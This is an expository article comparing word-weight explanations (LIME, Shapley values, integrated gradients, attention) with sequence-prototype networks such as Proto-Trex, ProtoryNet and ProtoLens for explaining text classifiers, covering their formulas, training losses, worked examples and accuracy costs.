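# Sequence prototypes and word weights as explanations of text classifiers: which helps people understand?

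## What word weights and sequence prototypes show

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a restaurant review. Most are now neural networks, and people can't tell why a particular review was labelled negative by inspecting the millions of numbers inside one. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain individual decisions. Some score each word in the text by how much it pushed the classifier towards a label. Others show a different text (a phrase, a sentence or a short review) that the classifier treats as similar.

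Schramowski, Friedrich and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Generating Explanations for Transformer-based Language Models*, show word weights and a sequence prototype for the same restaurant review, which a classifier had labelled negative. Their figure colours the review's words blue if they pushed towards the positive label and red if they pushed towards the negative one, with a stronger colour for a stronger push. Below the review is a short complaint that the classifier matched to it, with the words "They literally treat you like you are bothering them". The colours show the reader which words counted. The complaint is another case with the same label, and the reader has to work out what it has in common with the review.

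The scores behind the colours are word weights, also called token attributions, saliency scores or highlights. Strictly, each score belongs to a token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model takes as input. The complaint is a sequence prototype, which is a phrase, sentence or short text that represents a typical case the classifier compared with the input.

### The claim for examples

Schramowski and colleagues built Proto-Trex, a classifier that produces such prototypes. They write that one could perhaps trace a decision back through all of a model's internal weights, but "humans are ill-equipped to interpret them", so a short descriptive sequence would be more intuitive. They also judge that, for the restaurant review, the coloured words, a post hoc explanation, can leave a user "clueless" while the prototypes help. In an older paper, *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues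 (2018) objected that attention-based image models "can only tell us which parts of the input they are looking at" and do not point to known cases that those parts resemble.

The claim that short example sequences should serve people better than word weights is plausible, but its sources support it less than one might expect. It assumes that word weights only show where in the text the evidence lay, and that people read them poorly. The "ill-equipped" remark is about the weights inside the network, which are very different to read from a dozen coloured words. The restaurant figure is an illustration, and the authors interpret it themselves.

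For the remark about human limits, Schramowski and colleagues cite *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020), which is also about images. *Right for the Right Concept* compares the usual heat map over a picture to a child who points at something but cannot say why it matters. In one example, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits from images in which each digit had its own colour. It reached 100% accuracy in training but only 23% on test images where colour no longer indicated the digit, because it had mostly learned the colours. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the heat map covered the digit, as it should, but nobody could tell from it that colour had caused the error.

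This limit of pointing probably applies to text too. As a remedy, Stammer and colleagues propose explanations in terms of symbolic concepts, which let a user give feedback such as "never focus on the color to make your decision". They don't propose examples, and they list prototype-based methods among those that very often stay at the level of the input. An example might not be enough because it doesn't show which similarity matters. Someone who sees the misread zero beside a nine of the same colour also sees the shape, slant and thickness of the strokes, and nothing indicates that the two images count as similar because of their colour. In the same way, the complaint about the restaurant may match the review because both describe rude staff, because both sound exasperated, or because of some turn of phrase that no human would think of.

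Chen and colleagues' own network marks parts of a photograph and shows the prototype each part resembles. So their objection supports adding examples to highlights, but does not by itself favour examples alone. Schramowski and colleagues also allow for this combination, since they describe prototypes as "either replacing or extending" current methods.

### Post hoc and built-in explanations

The two explanations of the restaurant review also differ in how they relate to the classifier's decision. The colours are a post hoc explanation, computed by a separate procedure after the classifier had decided. The prototype is a built-in explanation, because the classifier compares the review with it as a step in deciding.

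To compare texts, a prototype network first converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that the distance between two lists represents the difference between the two texts. It then computes a label from the similarity between the input's embedding and a set of learned prototype embeddings. Chen and colleagues emphasize this, arguing that their network uses its explanations during classification, whereas post hoc methods do not explain how a network actually reaches its decisions.

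Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Prototypes have an advantage here because they are built into the network, so its last steps can be inspected. A cautious reader might not rely heavily on this advantage, because the step from text to embedding is as opaque as in any other neural network, and that step determines which texts end up close together.

The distinction also does not fully match the choice between words and examples. Attention weights, described below, are word weights that the model itself computes and uses, while anyone can search an ordinary classifier's training data for similar texts after the fact.

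### Ways of computing word weights

Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts the methods for weighting words into families that are still in use: perturbation (which includes deletion), gradients, local surrogate models such as LIME, Shapley values and attention. Researchers have recently adapted them to language models that generate text. Each family has a different definition of how much a word mattered.

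**Deletion** is the simplest method. A word's weight is the change in the classifier's output when that word is removed. Jain and Wallace (2019) use a version they call leave-one-out in *Attention is not Explanation*. For each position in the text, they compare the output with and without the word there and take half the sum of the absolute differences across all labels. This measures the size of the effect but not its direction, which can be kept by using the signed difference in the positive score instead.

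Deleting a word to measure its weight assumes that the remaining text is still a reasonable input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) raises the same concern about images with altered pixels, where the score may drop only because the network saw nothing like the altered image in training. Deleting one word at a time also misses redundancy. If a review calls the food both "awful" and "disgusting", removing either word may barely change the score, in which case both get weights near zero.

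**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many words at once and does so thousands of times. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it, and it produced the colours on the restaurant review. The procedure makes perturbed copies of the text by drawing at random how many words to keep and which ones. It runs the classifier on every copy. Then it fits a linear model $g$, with one coefficient per word, that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Copies that stay close to the original count for more. The fit minimises

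$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x$ is the original text, $z$ a perturbed copy, $z'$ the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros for words present and absent, and $f(z)$ the classifier's output for it. $D$ is a distance, for text the cosine distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly a copy loses influence as it departs from the original. The coefficients are the word weights. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only a fixed number of words to have a weight at all.

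LIME's best-known text example is a good argument for word weights. A classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that, for one post, the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were labeled as atheism. In this case, seeing which words the classifier relied on was enough for anyone to distrust it.

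LIME assumes that the classifier behaves roughly linearly near the text being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where it does not, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggest measuring the fit on the perturbed copies and reporting it to the user. They also call the method fairly robust to noise from the random sampling because it weights the copies by distance, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

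**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the explanation method SHAP on them. Imagine adding the words of the text one at a time, in every possible order. A word's weight is the average change in the output at the moment when that word enters:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

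$F$ is the set of all words in the text, $S$ is a subset that leaves out word $i$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the words of $S$ come before word $i$.

Shapley values are attractive because they are the only weights that meet three conditions together. Lundberg and Lee prove this for explanations that give each feature one weight and add the weights up. The weights plus a base value must equal the model's output. A feature missing from the input must get no weight. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's weight must not fall. LIME's hand-picked distance weighting breaks the first or the last of these conditions, and Lundberg and Lee derive a different weighting that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values.

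These methods require a lot of computation and one awkward assumption. A text of twenty words has over a million subsets, so in practice the methods sample them. A classifier also usually cannot compute an output when some words are unknown. Lundberg and Lee define that output as the expected output given the known words, and suggest assuming that features are independent to simplify the calculation. But words in a sentence are strongly dependent. For example, after "Los", the next word is very likely to be "Angeles".

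**Integrated gradients** is a method that uses the network's internal gradients. A gradient is a slope, the rate at which the output changes as one input number changes. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the slope at the input can mislead, using the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns $x$ no importance, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

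Their remedy is to start from a neutral baseline $x'$, for text an embedding of all zeros, move in a straight line to the real input $x$, and accumulate the slopes on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A token's embedding consists of many numbers, so its word weight is the sum of the weights of those numbers. The word weights add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

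The method assumes that the zero embedding represents the absence of content, and that the network behaves sensibly on the points in between, which don't correspond to actual words.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both rest on appealing axioms, but they can assign different weights to the same inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients credit the whole output to the input of 1, while Shapley values credit half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right. A reader who wants a single weight for a word therefore has to choose a definition first.

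**Attention weights** require no extra work because the model already computes them. In the classifiers that Jain and Wallace studied, an encoder turns the token embeddings into one vector $h_t$ per token. A scoring function scores each vector, and the softmax function converts the scores into nonnegative weights $\alpha_t$ that sum to one. The final layer uses the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. People who display these weights as an explanation assume that the tokens with high weights are responsible for the output. Because the weights are never negative, they cannot show whether a token pushed towards a label or away from it.

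Jain and Wallace found reason to doubt the assumption. For a negative film review, their model put much of its attention on "waste". When they substituted attention weights that favoured other tokens, including "was", the model's output stayed at 0.01. Across a large set of film reviews, attention agreed only modestly with gradients (a rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement) and with leave-one-out deletion (about 0.30). Those figures are for a recurrent encoder, which reads the text in order in both directions. With an encoder that processes each token separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. This is probably because a recurrent encoder mixes neighbouring words into each vector, so attention to a position no longer reflects only the word there.

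In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a milder verdict. After altering the attention weights in trained text classifiers, they concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator of it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), they argued that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation, and they proposed four tests of when it can serve as one. But in one of their own tests, they found alternative weights for the same predictions.

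### A worked example: "not bad"

Many doubts about word weights come down to how words combine, and two words are enough to show the problem. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a classifier gives these scores for the positive label:

| Words present | Positive score |
| --- | --- |
| neither | 0.5 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "not bad" | 0.7 |

The two words can be added in either order. If "not" comes first, it moves the score from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1. If it comes after "bad", it moves the score from 0.1 to 0.7, a change of +0.6. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these two changes, +0.25. For "bad", the change is −0.4 when it comes first and +0.3 when it comes after "not", so its Shapley value is −0.05.

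The two weights correctly sum to +0.20, the difference between 0.5 and 0.7. But the classifier has learned that "not" reverses "bad", which a list with one number per word cannot record. On its own, "not" lowers the score, and "bad" has a large effect with or without "not", but in opposite directions. A reader who sees a blue "not" and a very faintly red "bad" would naturally but wrongly conclude that the classifier treats "not" as mildly positive and that "bad" barely affects the score.

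Other methods give different weights for the same classifier. Deletion assigns +0.6 to "not" and +0.3 to "bad", so "bad" is clearly blue, and the weights sum to 0.9 although the score moved by only 0.2. LIME's weights depend on $\sigma$. If all four versions of the text count equally, the linear fit reproduces the Shapley weights, and it predicts a score of 0.525 for "not bad" where the classifier gives 0.7. If $\sigma$ is so small that the empty text hardly counts, the fit approaches the deletion weights. As $\sigma$ shrinks, "bad" therefore changes from red to blue because of a setting that the reader never sees. Integrated gradients cannot be calculated from the table because they also depend on the classifier's output for half-faded embeddings.

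This objection applies to weights for single words. Sun also describes explanations that score every pair of tokens, and others that score pairs of phrases. In a fact-checking example from the thesis, the single-token explanation highlights words such as "Rodney", "California" and "USA", while the phrase-level one links "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County". A pair score would capture the reversal in "not bad", where "bad" changes the score by +0.3 with "not" present and by −0.4 without it, a difference of 0.7. But a review of twenty words has 190 pairs, so a reader has to go through them all or trust a rule that leaves most of them out.

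A prototype does not explicitly show that "not" reverses the meaning of "bad" either. If the classifier matched "not bad" to a training review that reads "not terrible at all", a reader might guess the pattern without being shown it. Sarcasm raises the same difficulty for a whole sentence, since every word may be complimentary even though the sentence is a criticism.

### Prototypes and reasoning from cases

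Researchers hope that people already know how to use prototypes. Chen and colleagues point to radiologists, who compare a suspected tumour with typical tumour images, and they designed their bird classifier to work in a similar way. Schramowski and colleagues apply the idea to text, with a network that classifies a review by comparing it with learned prototypes and shows the reader the nearest real sequences. They note that humans behave very similarly when they use case-based reasoning, drawing on one case to judge the next. *ProtoTEx* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) classifies propaganda on the same principle. Its decisions depend on the distance between the input and the prototypes, and its explanations consist of the most similar training examples. A whole sentence keeps its grammar and tone, which a row of coloured words breaks up. But the analogy with the radiologist concerns only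 the form of the reasoning. A radiologist chooses the comparison for medical reasons and can say which feature makes two tumours alike, whereas the network relies on distances between embeddings. It is an open question whether readers can tell which similarities those distances reflect.

### What "helps understanding" could mean

Researchers report that both word weights and sequence prototypes help people, but they have measured different things. Ribeiro and colleagues found that non-experts using LIME could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better. Lundberg and Lee used studies with people to argue that SHAP values agree better with human intuition. Das and colleagues report that prototypes helped non-experts recognise propaganda in online news. However, people could do well on this last task without learning anything about the classifier, because good examples of propaganda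 teach them what propaganda looks like.

Sun distinguishes faithfulness from two properties that involve people. Plausibility is whether an explanation appears coherent and convincing, and researchers often measure it by comparing the highlighted words with those that human annotators would have chosen. Utility is whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as predicting the model's output. How well a person can make that prediction is usually called simulatability.

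An explanation can easily have one of these properties and lack another. In the newsgroup example, LIME's explanation scores badly on plausibility because no annotator would have marked "Posting" as evidence of atheism. Highlighting such an implausible word made the explanation valuable, because it exposed a fault in the classifier. An explanation that highlighted "God" and "belief" would have looked much better but left the fault in place. People who rate how clear or helpful an explanation feels cannot detect this problem, because they do not know what the classifier computed.

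Of these measures, simulatability comes closest to testing the claim about prototypes. For the restaurant classifier, an experimenter could show one group of people coloured words and another group prototypes, then ask both groups to predict the classifier's output for a new review: "They never treat you like you are bothering them." People who think the classifier compares meanings will predict positive, while those who think it compares wording will predict negative. The correct prediction is whatever the classifier outputs, even if it misclassifies the review.

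## How a prototype network learns and uses its sequences

Knowing how the classifier compares texts would help people predict its label for "They never treat you like you are bothering them". *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models* (Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation for Proto-Trex, the classifier behind the restaurant example. Other prototype networks for text follow much the same steps but compare different units, from whole documents down to phrases of a few words.

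### From text to label

An encoder first turns the review into an embedding $e$. In Proto-Trex, the encoder is a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, such as BERT, GPT-2 or SBERT, a variant of BERT that produces one vector per sentence. The network also contains $m$ prototype vectors $p_1,\dots,p_m$, each the same length as $e$. Training adjusts these vectors like the network's other parameters, and at first they don't correspond to any text.

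The network computes the similarity between $e$ and every prototype. It multiplies each similarity by a class weight, adds up the products to get one score per label, and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax:

$$s_j=\mathrm{sim}(e,p_j),\qquad \ell_c=\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{c,j}\,s_j,\qquad \Pr(c)=\frac{\exp(\ell_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\ell_{c'})}$$

The class weight $w_{c,j}$ is how much similarity to prototype $j$ counts towards label $c$. Only the similarities change from one review to the next, since the weights are the same for every input. Anyone given the weights and similarities could recompute the decision with simple arithmetic.

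Prototype networks measure similarity in different ways. Proto-Trex works best with the cosine, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. With GPT-2 as the encoder, it reached 95.32% accuracy on Yelp reviews with the cosine and 94.99% with plain distance. *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* (Hong, Baek and Wang, 2020) introduces ProtoryNet, which uses $\exp(-d/\psi^2)$, where $d$ is the Euclidean distance and $\psi^2=10$. The value is 1 when a sentence and a prototype coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. This resembles a Gaussian kernel, which would square the distance. *Proto-lm* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2023) inverts the distance, so that a small distance gives a large similarity. ProtoTEx, the propaganda classifier, passes squared distances directly to the last layer, where a close match appears as a small number.

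None of these values means much outside its own network. A cosine of 0.52 doesn't mean that two reviews are half alike.

### Why the top example may not be the closest one

Friedrich and colleagues rank the prototypes they show by importance, which is similarity times class weight. For the review "I really like the good food and kind service here", the SBERT version of Proto-Trex produced this ranking:

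| Prototype (extract) | Similarity | Class weight | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Great hidden gem [...] Great friends great times" | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
| "Service was great and food was awesome" | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
| "I found this place very inviting and welcoming" | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| "the service is amazing and awesome!" | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The top prototype is the least similar of the four, but its class weight is large enough to rank it first despite its middling similarity. It mentions neither food nor service, while the one below it mentions both. The word-level version of Proto-Trex shows a milder case on the same review, where a prototype with similarity 0.43 and weight 17.13 ranked above one with similarity 0.56 and weight 12.14. For the restaurant review discussed earlier, ranking by similarity and ranking by importance give the same order. Of the three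 prototypes shown for it, the complaint about being a bother had both the highest similarity (0.58) and the highest importance (4.01).

Here the text at the top of the list is not the one most similar to the review, though a reader who sees only that text will probably assume it is. The "hidden gem" review may work as a general detector of praise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its similarity is about 0.5 to almost any favourable review and about 0.2 to almost any complaint. It then adds roughly 4.0 to the positive score of a favourable review and 1.6 to that of a complaint, whatever the reviewer wrote about. That would help the classifier but tell the reader very little about this particular review. Printing the similarity beside the importance, as Friedrich and colleagues do, at least lets the reader see the mismatch.

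### The terms of the training loss

Training minimises a loss, a single number that grows when the network does something its designers don't want. A loss that rewarded only correct labels would leave the prototype vectors free to settle anywhere. Proto-Trex therefore adds several terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}+\lambda_1\mathrm{Clst}+\lambda_2\mathrm{Sep}+\lambda_3\mathrm{Distr}+\lambda_4\mathrm{Divers}+\lambda_5\lVert w\rVert_1$$

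For a network that compares whole sentences, the four middle terms are

$$\mathrm{Clst}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j\in P(y_i)}\mathrm{sim}(e_i,p_j),\qquad \mathrm{Sep}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j\notin P(y_i)}\mathrm{sim}(e_i,p_j)$$

$$\mathrm{Distr}=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}\,\mathrm{sim}(e_i,p_j),\qquad \mathrm{Divers}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{k\neq j}\mathrm{sim}(p_j,p_k)$$

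Here $n$ is the number of training texts, $y_i$ is the correct label of text $i$, and $P(y_i)$ is the set of prototypes that belong to that label. The $\lambda$s set how much each term counts. (Friedrich and colleagues print the smallest similarity in each formula where their description calls for the largest, probably a slip from converting distances into similarities.)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Xie and colleagues varied its share of the loss from 0 to 1 on film reviews. At 0, the prototypes did not help with classification. Accuracy peaked at a share of 0.3 and declined at higher shares, where the researchers also judged the matched prototypes to be less representative.

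The clustering term, Clst, encourages the network to place each training text close to at least one prototype of its own label. Hong and colleagues report that without a term of this kind, the prototypes drifted away from the sentences during training. A prototype far from any sentence can still help to separate two labels, but no real sentence would represent it accurately.

Separation (Sep) penalises a text's similarity to prototypes of other labels. Without it, a prototype can end up between the classes, and the network may then use what Friedrich and colleagues call negative reasoning, where it classifies a review as positive because the review is unlike some complaint. This is hard to learn from because a review can differ from a complaint in many ways. Friedrich and colleagues also clamp the class weights to discourage negative reasoning. Xie and colleagues are less strict, and present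 distance from the "Very Negative" prototypes as part of the explanation for a "Very Positive" label.

Clustering ensures that every text has a prototype nearby, but if a few prototypes cover all the texts, the others could be far from every text. The distribution term, Distr, therefore penalizes prototypes that have no training text close to them. Das and colleagues train ProtoTEx with the same two requirements, written as squared distances.

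Without the diversity term, Divers, several prototypes for one label can converge on the same spot and become redundant. ProtoryNet's version penalises the network when the two closest prototypes are less than a set distance apart. Hong and colleagues suspect that once a few prototypes cover the data, this penalty pushes the surplus ones away from all the sentences.

The last term adds up the absolute values of the class weights. Friedrich and colleagues include it to prevent overfitting and too much reliance on a single prototype. It seems a weak safeguard against such reliance, since the penalty depends on the total and not on how it is divided among the weights. The "hidden gem" prototype got its weight of 8.07 in training that included this term.

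Tests of the extra terms have measured accuracy more than readability. Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification Through Prototype Learning*, removed the diversity term from ProtoLens, a network that matches phrases, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points on five sets of reviews. Hong and colleagues found that ProtoryNet stayed accurate on hotel reviews across a wide range of weights for its two extra terms. A network can evidently classify well with prototypes that nobody could read, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the terms have made the prototypes readable.

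### From a vector to a readable text

Embeddings don't convert back into words, so to show a prototype to a person, the designers have to find a training text whose embedding is close to it. Projection in the strict sense then moves the prototype onto that text's embedding, so that the text shown is exactly what the network compares with the input. Proto-Trex does this for its sentence-level prototypes, then retrains the last layer to suit their new positions. ProtoryNet projects its prototypes every ten passes through the training data.

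Friedrich and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network loses when projection moves its prototypes onto real training texts. With SBERT as the encoder, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.6% on Yelp reviews, from 83.2% to 80.1% on film reviews, and from 83.1% to 73.2% on toxic comments. With the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the losses were between 6 and 13 points. Adding prototypes without projecting them had lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for either encoder on any of the three data sets, so almost all of the loss comes from making each prototype a real text. The learned vectors apparently held useful information that no single comment in the training data contained, at least when the network had only ten prototypes.

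The alternative is to leave the prototype's vector where it is and show the nearest text. Friedrich and colleagues do this for word-level Proto-Trex, whose prototypes are groups of four tokens, because they found projection unsuitable there. In a language model such as GPT-2, the vector for a word also carries information about the words before it. The four highlighted words therefore show only part of what their vectors encode, and those vectors only approximate the prototype. A reader can't tell from the words how large either difference is. Proto-Trex reached its best accuracy on Yelp, 95.3%, with GPT-2, but the texts this network displays only approximate its prototypes, unlike those of the SBERT network.

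ProtoTEx and proto-lm also label their prototypes in this looser way. ProtoTEx shows the training examples nearest to each prototype. Proto-lm searches only the training texts from the prototype's own class, so the text it shows always matches that class, but this could hide that the prototype lies closer to texts from another class.

Wei and Zhu chose a compromise for ProtoLens. They group the training sentences into clusters and keep the 50 sentences nearest each cluster's centre as candidates. During training, each prototype moves towards the average of its three nearest candidates, all the way if it is close and by a limited step if it is far away. This alignment with real sentences helped, as accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points without it. But a prototype at the average of three sentences is not identical to any of them, so the reader has to work out what the three have in common. That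 is easy for one prototype, whose sentences all complain about special effects or camera work. For another, the sentences range over "incoherent", "boring" and "too predictable", and it's less clear what idea they share beyond dislike.

### Whole texts, sentences and phrases

ProSeNet, which Ming and colleagues published in 2019, compares the whole input with whole training texts. Hong and colleagues object that this works badly for long documents. They imagine a review that complains about the wait, praises the food, complains about the waiter and concludes that the meal was not worth the money. Even if the network finds a similar review, the reader has to guess which of these points the two share.

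ProtoTEx also embeds each input as a whole, though its inputs are single sentences from news articles. It was designed to handle labels that have no content of their own. A sentence counts as free of propaganda because it lacks signs of propaganda, whereas a negative review contains complaints. Das and colleagues assign one negative prototype to the propaganda-free label and the other 19 prototypes to the propaganda sentences. They alternate between two training phases, one that moves the prototypes towards the training examples and one that moves the examples towards the prototypes. Each phase handles one label at a time.

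The full network reached a macro F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for a simpler version without the negative prototype. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the two labels. The simpler version also lacked the alternating training, so the gain can't be attributed to the negative prototype alone. In the full network, sentences without propaganda were closest only to the negative prototype. Their explanations are therefore not very informative, because they all point to the same few ordinary news sentences. Word weights do no better here, since they can't highlight a word that is absent.

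ProtoryNet matches each sentence of the input to the single most similar prototype. Its explanation lists these prototypes in order, each with the score the network gives that prototype alone, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). For a negative Yelp review that begins "I used to LOVE this place", the first match is "I love this place", with a score of 0.972. The next sentence, which calls the service terrible, matches "Food was terrible", at 0.011. The reader can follow the change of mood, which a single matched review would not show.

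Some individual matches are less reassuring. "Food was terrible" has the right mood but the wrong subject. In a favourable review, the sentence "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" matches a prototype whose author would rather spend "that kind of money" somewhere with good service. That prototype scores 0.028. Hong and colleagues interpret this as the network detecting a negative aspect of the restaurant, its price. But the customer thought the price was fair, so the match seems to reflect the topic of money rather than the customer's judgement. Someone who sees both sentences can spot the error, which counts in favour of showing examples, but they still couldn't predict whether the next match will follow topic or mood.

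ProtoryNet also passes its sequence of similarities to an LSTM, a recurrent network with a running memory, instead of multiplying them by fixed class weights. Hong and colleagues tried replacing the LSTM with two methods that people can inspect, a decision tree and a logistic regression, which used only the scores of the matched prototypes. The better of the two was about 4 to 11 points less accurate than the LSTM, depending on the data. The trajectory therefore shows readers what goes into the LSTM but not how the LSTM uses it, and much of the network's accuracy depends on that step.

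The choice of unit also affects accuracy. Hong and colleagues compared ProSeNet with a ProtoryNet whose encoder they had not retrained. On Yelp reviews of 25 words or more, ProtoryNet was more accurate, at 94.9% to ProSeNet's 93.1%. On shorter reviews, ProSeNet reached 94.3% and ProtoryNet 86.3%, perhaps because a sequence of one or two matches gives the LSTM little information.

Proto-lm returns to one vector per text, an attention-weighted average of the token embeddings. The reader sees highlighted words together with the matched training texts, a combination that seems to address Chen and colleagues' objection to bare highlights. But the highlights are attention weights, so the doubts about attention weights apply to them too. When Friedrich and colleagues let an attention layer choose the words to compare in word-level Proto-Trex, it tended to pick punctuation and uninformative words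 such as "the". A sliding window over neighbouring words was easier to read and more accurate with all three encoders they tried.

*ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) matches phrases of flexible length. Wei and Zhu illustrate the need for this with the sentence "The visuals were stunning, but the plot was too predictable", which contains two opposite judgements. For each prototype, ProtoLens cuts the text into short overlapping pieces and computes how similar each piece is to the prototype. A small network then fits a few bell curves to the pattern of similarities along the text and selects the curve with the largest weight. The phrase runs from $\mu-\sigma$ to $\mu+\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the curve's centre and $\sigma$ is its width. ProtoLens encodes that phrase again, computes its cosine similarity to the prototype, and feeds the results for all prototypes into a logistic regression.

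In a favourable film review, ProtoLens paired "highly entertaining flick" with training sentences about entertaining films, and "some great actors playing these characters" with sentences about good acting. This design leaves the reader less to guess than the others do, because it shows which part of the input each example is supposed to resemble. It also makes mistakes easier to see. In an unfavourable review, ProtoLens extracted "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours", which is hardly a criticism by itself, and paired it with sentences from people who had to force themselves to go on or who gave up halfway. The similarity was 0.676, higher than for the same review's complaint about cheap special effects.

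Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, extend the approach from classifiers to models that generate text. Their network, PRISM, predicts the next token. At each position it selects a few prototypes with the highest cosine similarity to the model's internal state $z_t$ and uses them to rebuild that state. Whatever they can't rebuild remains as a residual $r_t$:

$$\ell_t = W r_t+\sum_{i\in\mathcal{K}_t} a_{t,i}\,(W p_i)$$

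$\ell_t$ holds the scores for every possible next token, $\mathcal{K}_t$ is the set of selected prototypes, $a_{t,i}$ is the nonnegative similarity of prototype $i$, and $W$ turns internal states into token scores. Models with up to 1.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of the same size or scored at most 2.5 points lower on average.

PRISM is not a text classifier, so its results can't show whether prototypes help people understand one. Its residual would still be worth copying, because a large one shows that the prototypes explain only part of the prediction. None of the classifiers above has an equivalent signal for the distance between a prototype and its caption. Ley and colleagues don't use strict projection, because a word in context could have many continuations and a single training example shows only one. Instead, they check that the prototypes stay near real tokens, and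 typically find an average similarity between 0.94 and 1.00 to the nearest one. They also had another language model write a short name and description for each prototype. Someone who reads only these summaries has to trust them without seeing the training examples.

### How many prototypes, and how many different ones

Proto-Trex uses 10 prototypes, ProtoTEx uses 20, and proto-lm uses about 1,000. Xie and colleagues chose the larger number for proto-lm because accuracy with the encoder RoBERTa-large rose until about 1,000 prototypes and then levelled off. They link this plateau to the length of the encoder's embeddings, which is 1,024 numbers.

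With ten prototypes, each a short review, anyone can read them all in a minute and know every example the classifier will ever use. With a thousand, people can only look at the few that score highest for a given input. The remaining prototypes also add to the score, and their combined effect could easily exceed that of the three or five shown.

Hong and colleagues found that much smaller sets can be enough. They started ProtoryNet with 200 prototypes, removed the ones that few sentences matched, and retrained the later layers. Between 7 and 23 prototypes remained, depending on the data, with no loss of accuracy. Before pruning on Amazon reviews, 92 of the 200 matched no sentence in the validation data. The most common one matched over 40% of the sentences, so a reader could not have learned much about any one of them from seeing it.

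Duplicates further reduce the effective number of prototypes. Das and colleagues took the five training examples nearest to each of ProtoTEx's 20 prototypes and found only 17 different texts out of a possible 100. After they normalised the distances for each input, the count rose to 88 and the macro F1 score rose from 0.69 to 0.75. In proto-lm, a setting $K$ determines how many prototypes each training text attracts and repels during training. As $K$ increased from 1, accuracy rose slightly, but the share of prototypes with a training text not shared by any other prototype fell sharply.

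Counting distinct texts still overstates how varied these networks' prototypes are. All ten of the Yelp prototypes in the SBERT version of Proto-Trex are different reviews, but a reader learns the same thing from two of them. One complains that "The staff is rude and totally incompetent", and the other describes customer service that was "Not helpful at all and very rude".

### What prototypes cost in accuracy

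Most of these papers claim that prototypes cost little or nothing. Their figures support this unevenly:

| Prototype network | Task | Ordinary classifier | With prototypes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proto-Trex, SBERT | Yelp reviews | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Proto-Trex, SBERT | toxic comments | 84.4% | 73.2% |
| Proto-Trex, GPT-2 (not projected) | Yelp reviews | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| ProtoTEx, BART-large | propaganda (macro F1) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
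| ProtoryNet, encoder retrained | IMDB film reviews | 93.1% (DistilBERT) | 91.4% |
| proto-lm, RoBERTa-large | IMDB film reviews | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| ProtoLens | IMDB film reviews | 84.6% (MPNet) | 90.3% |

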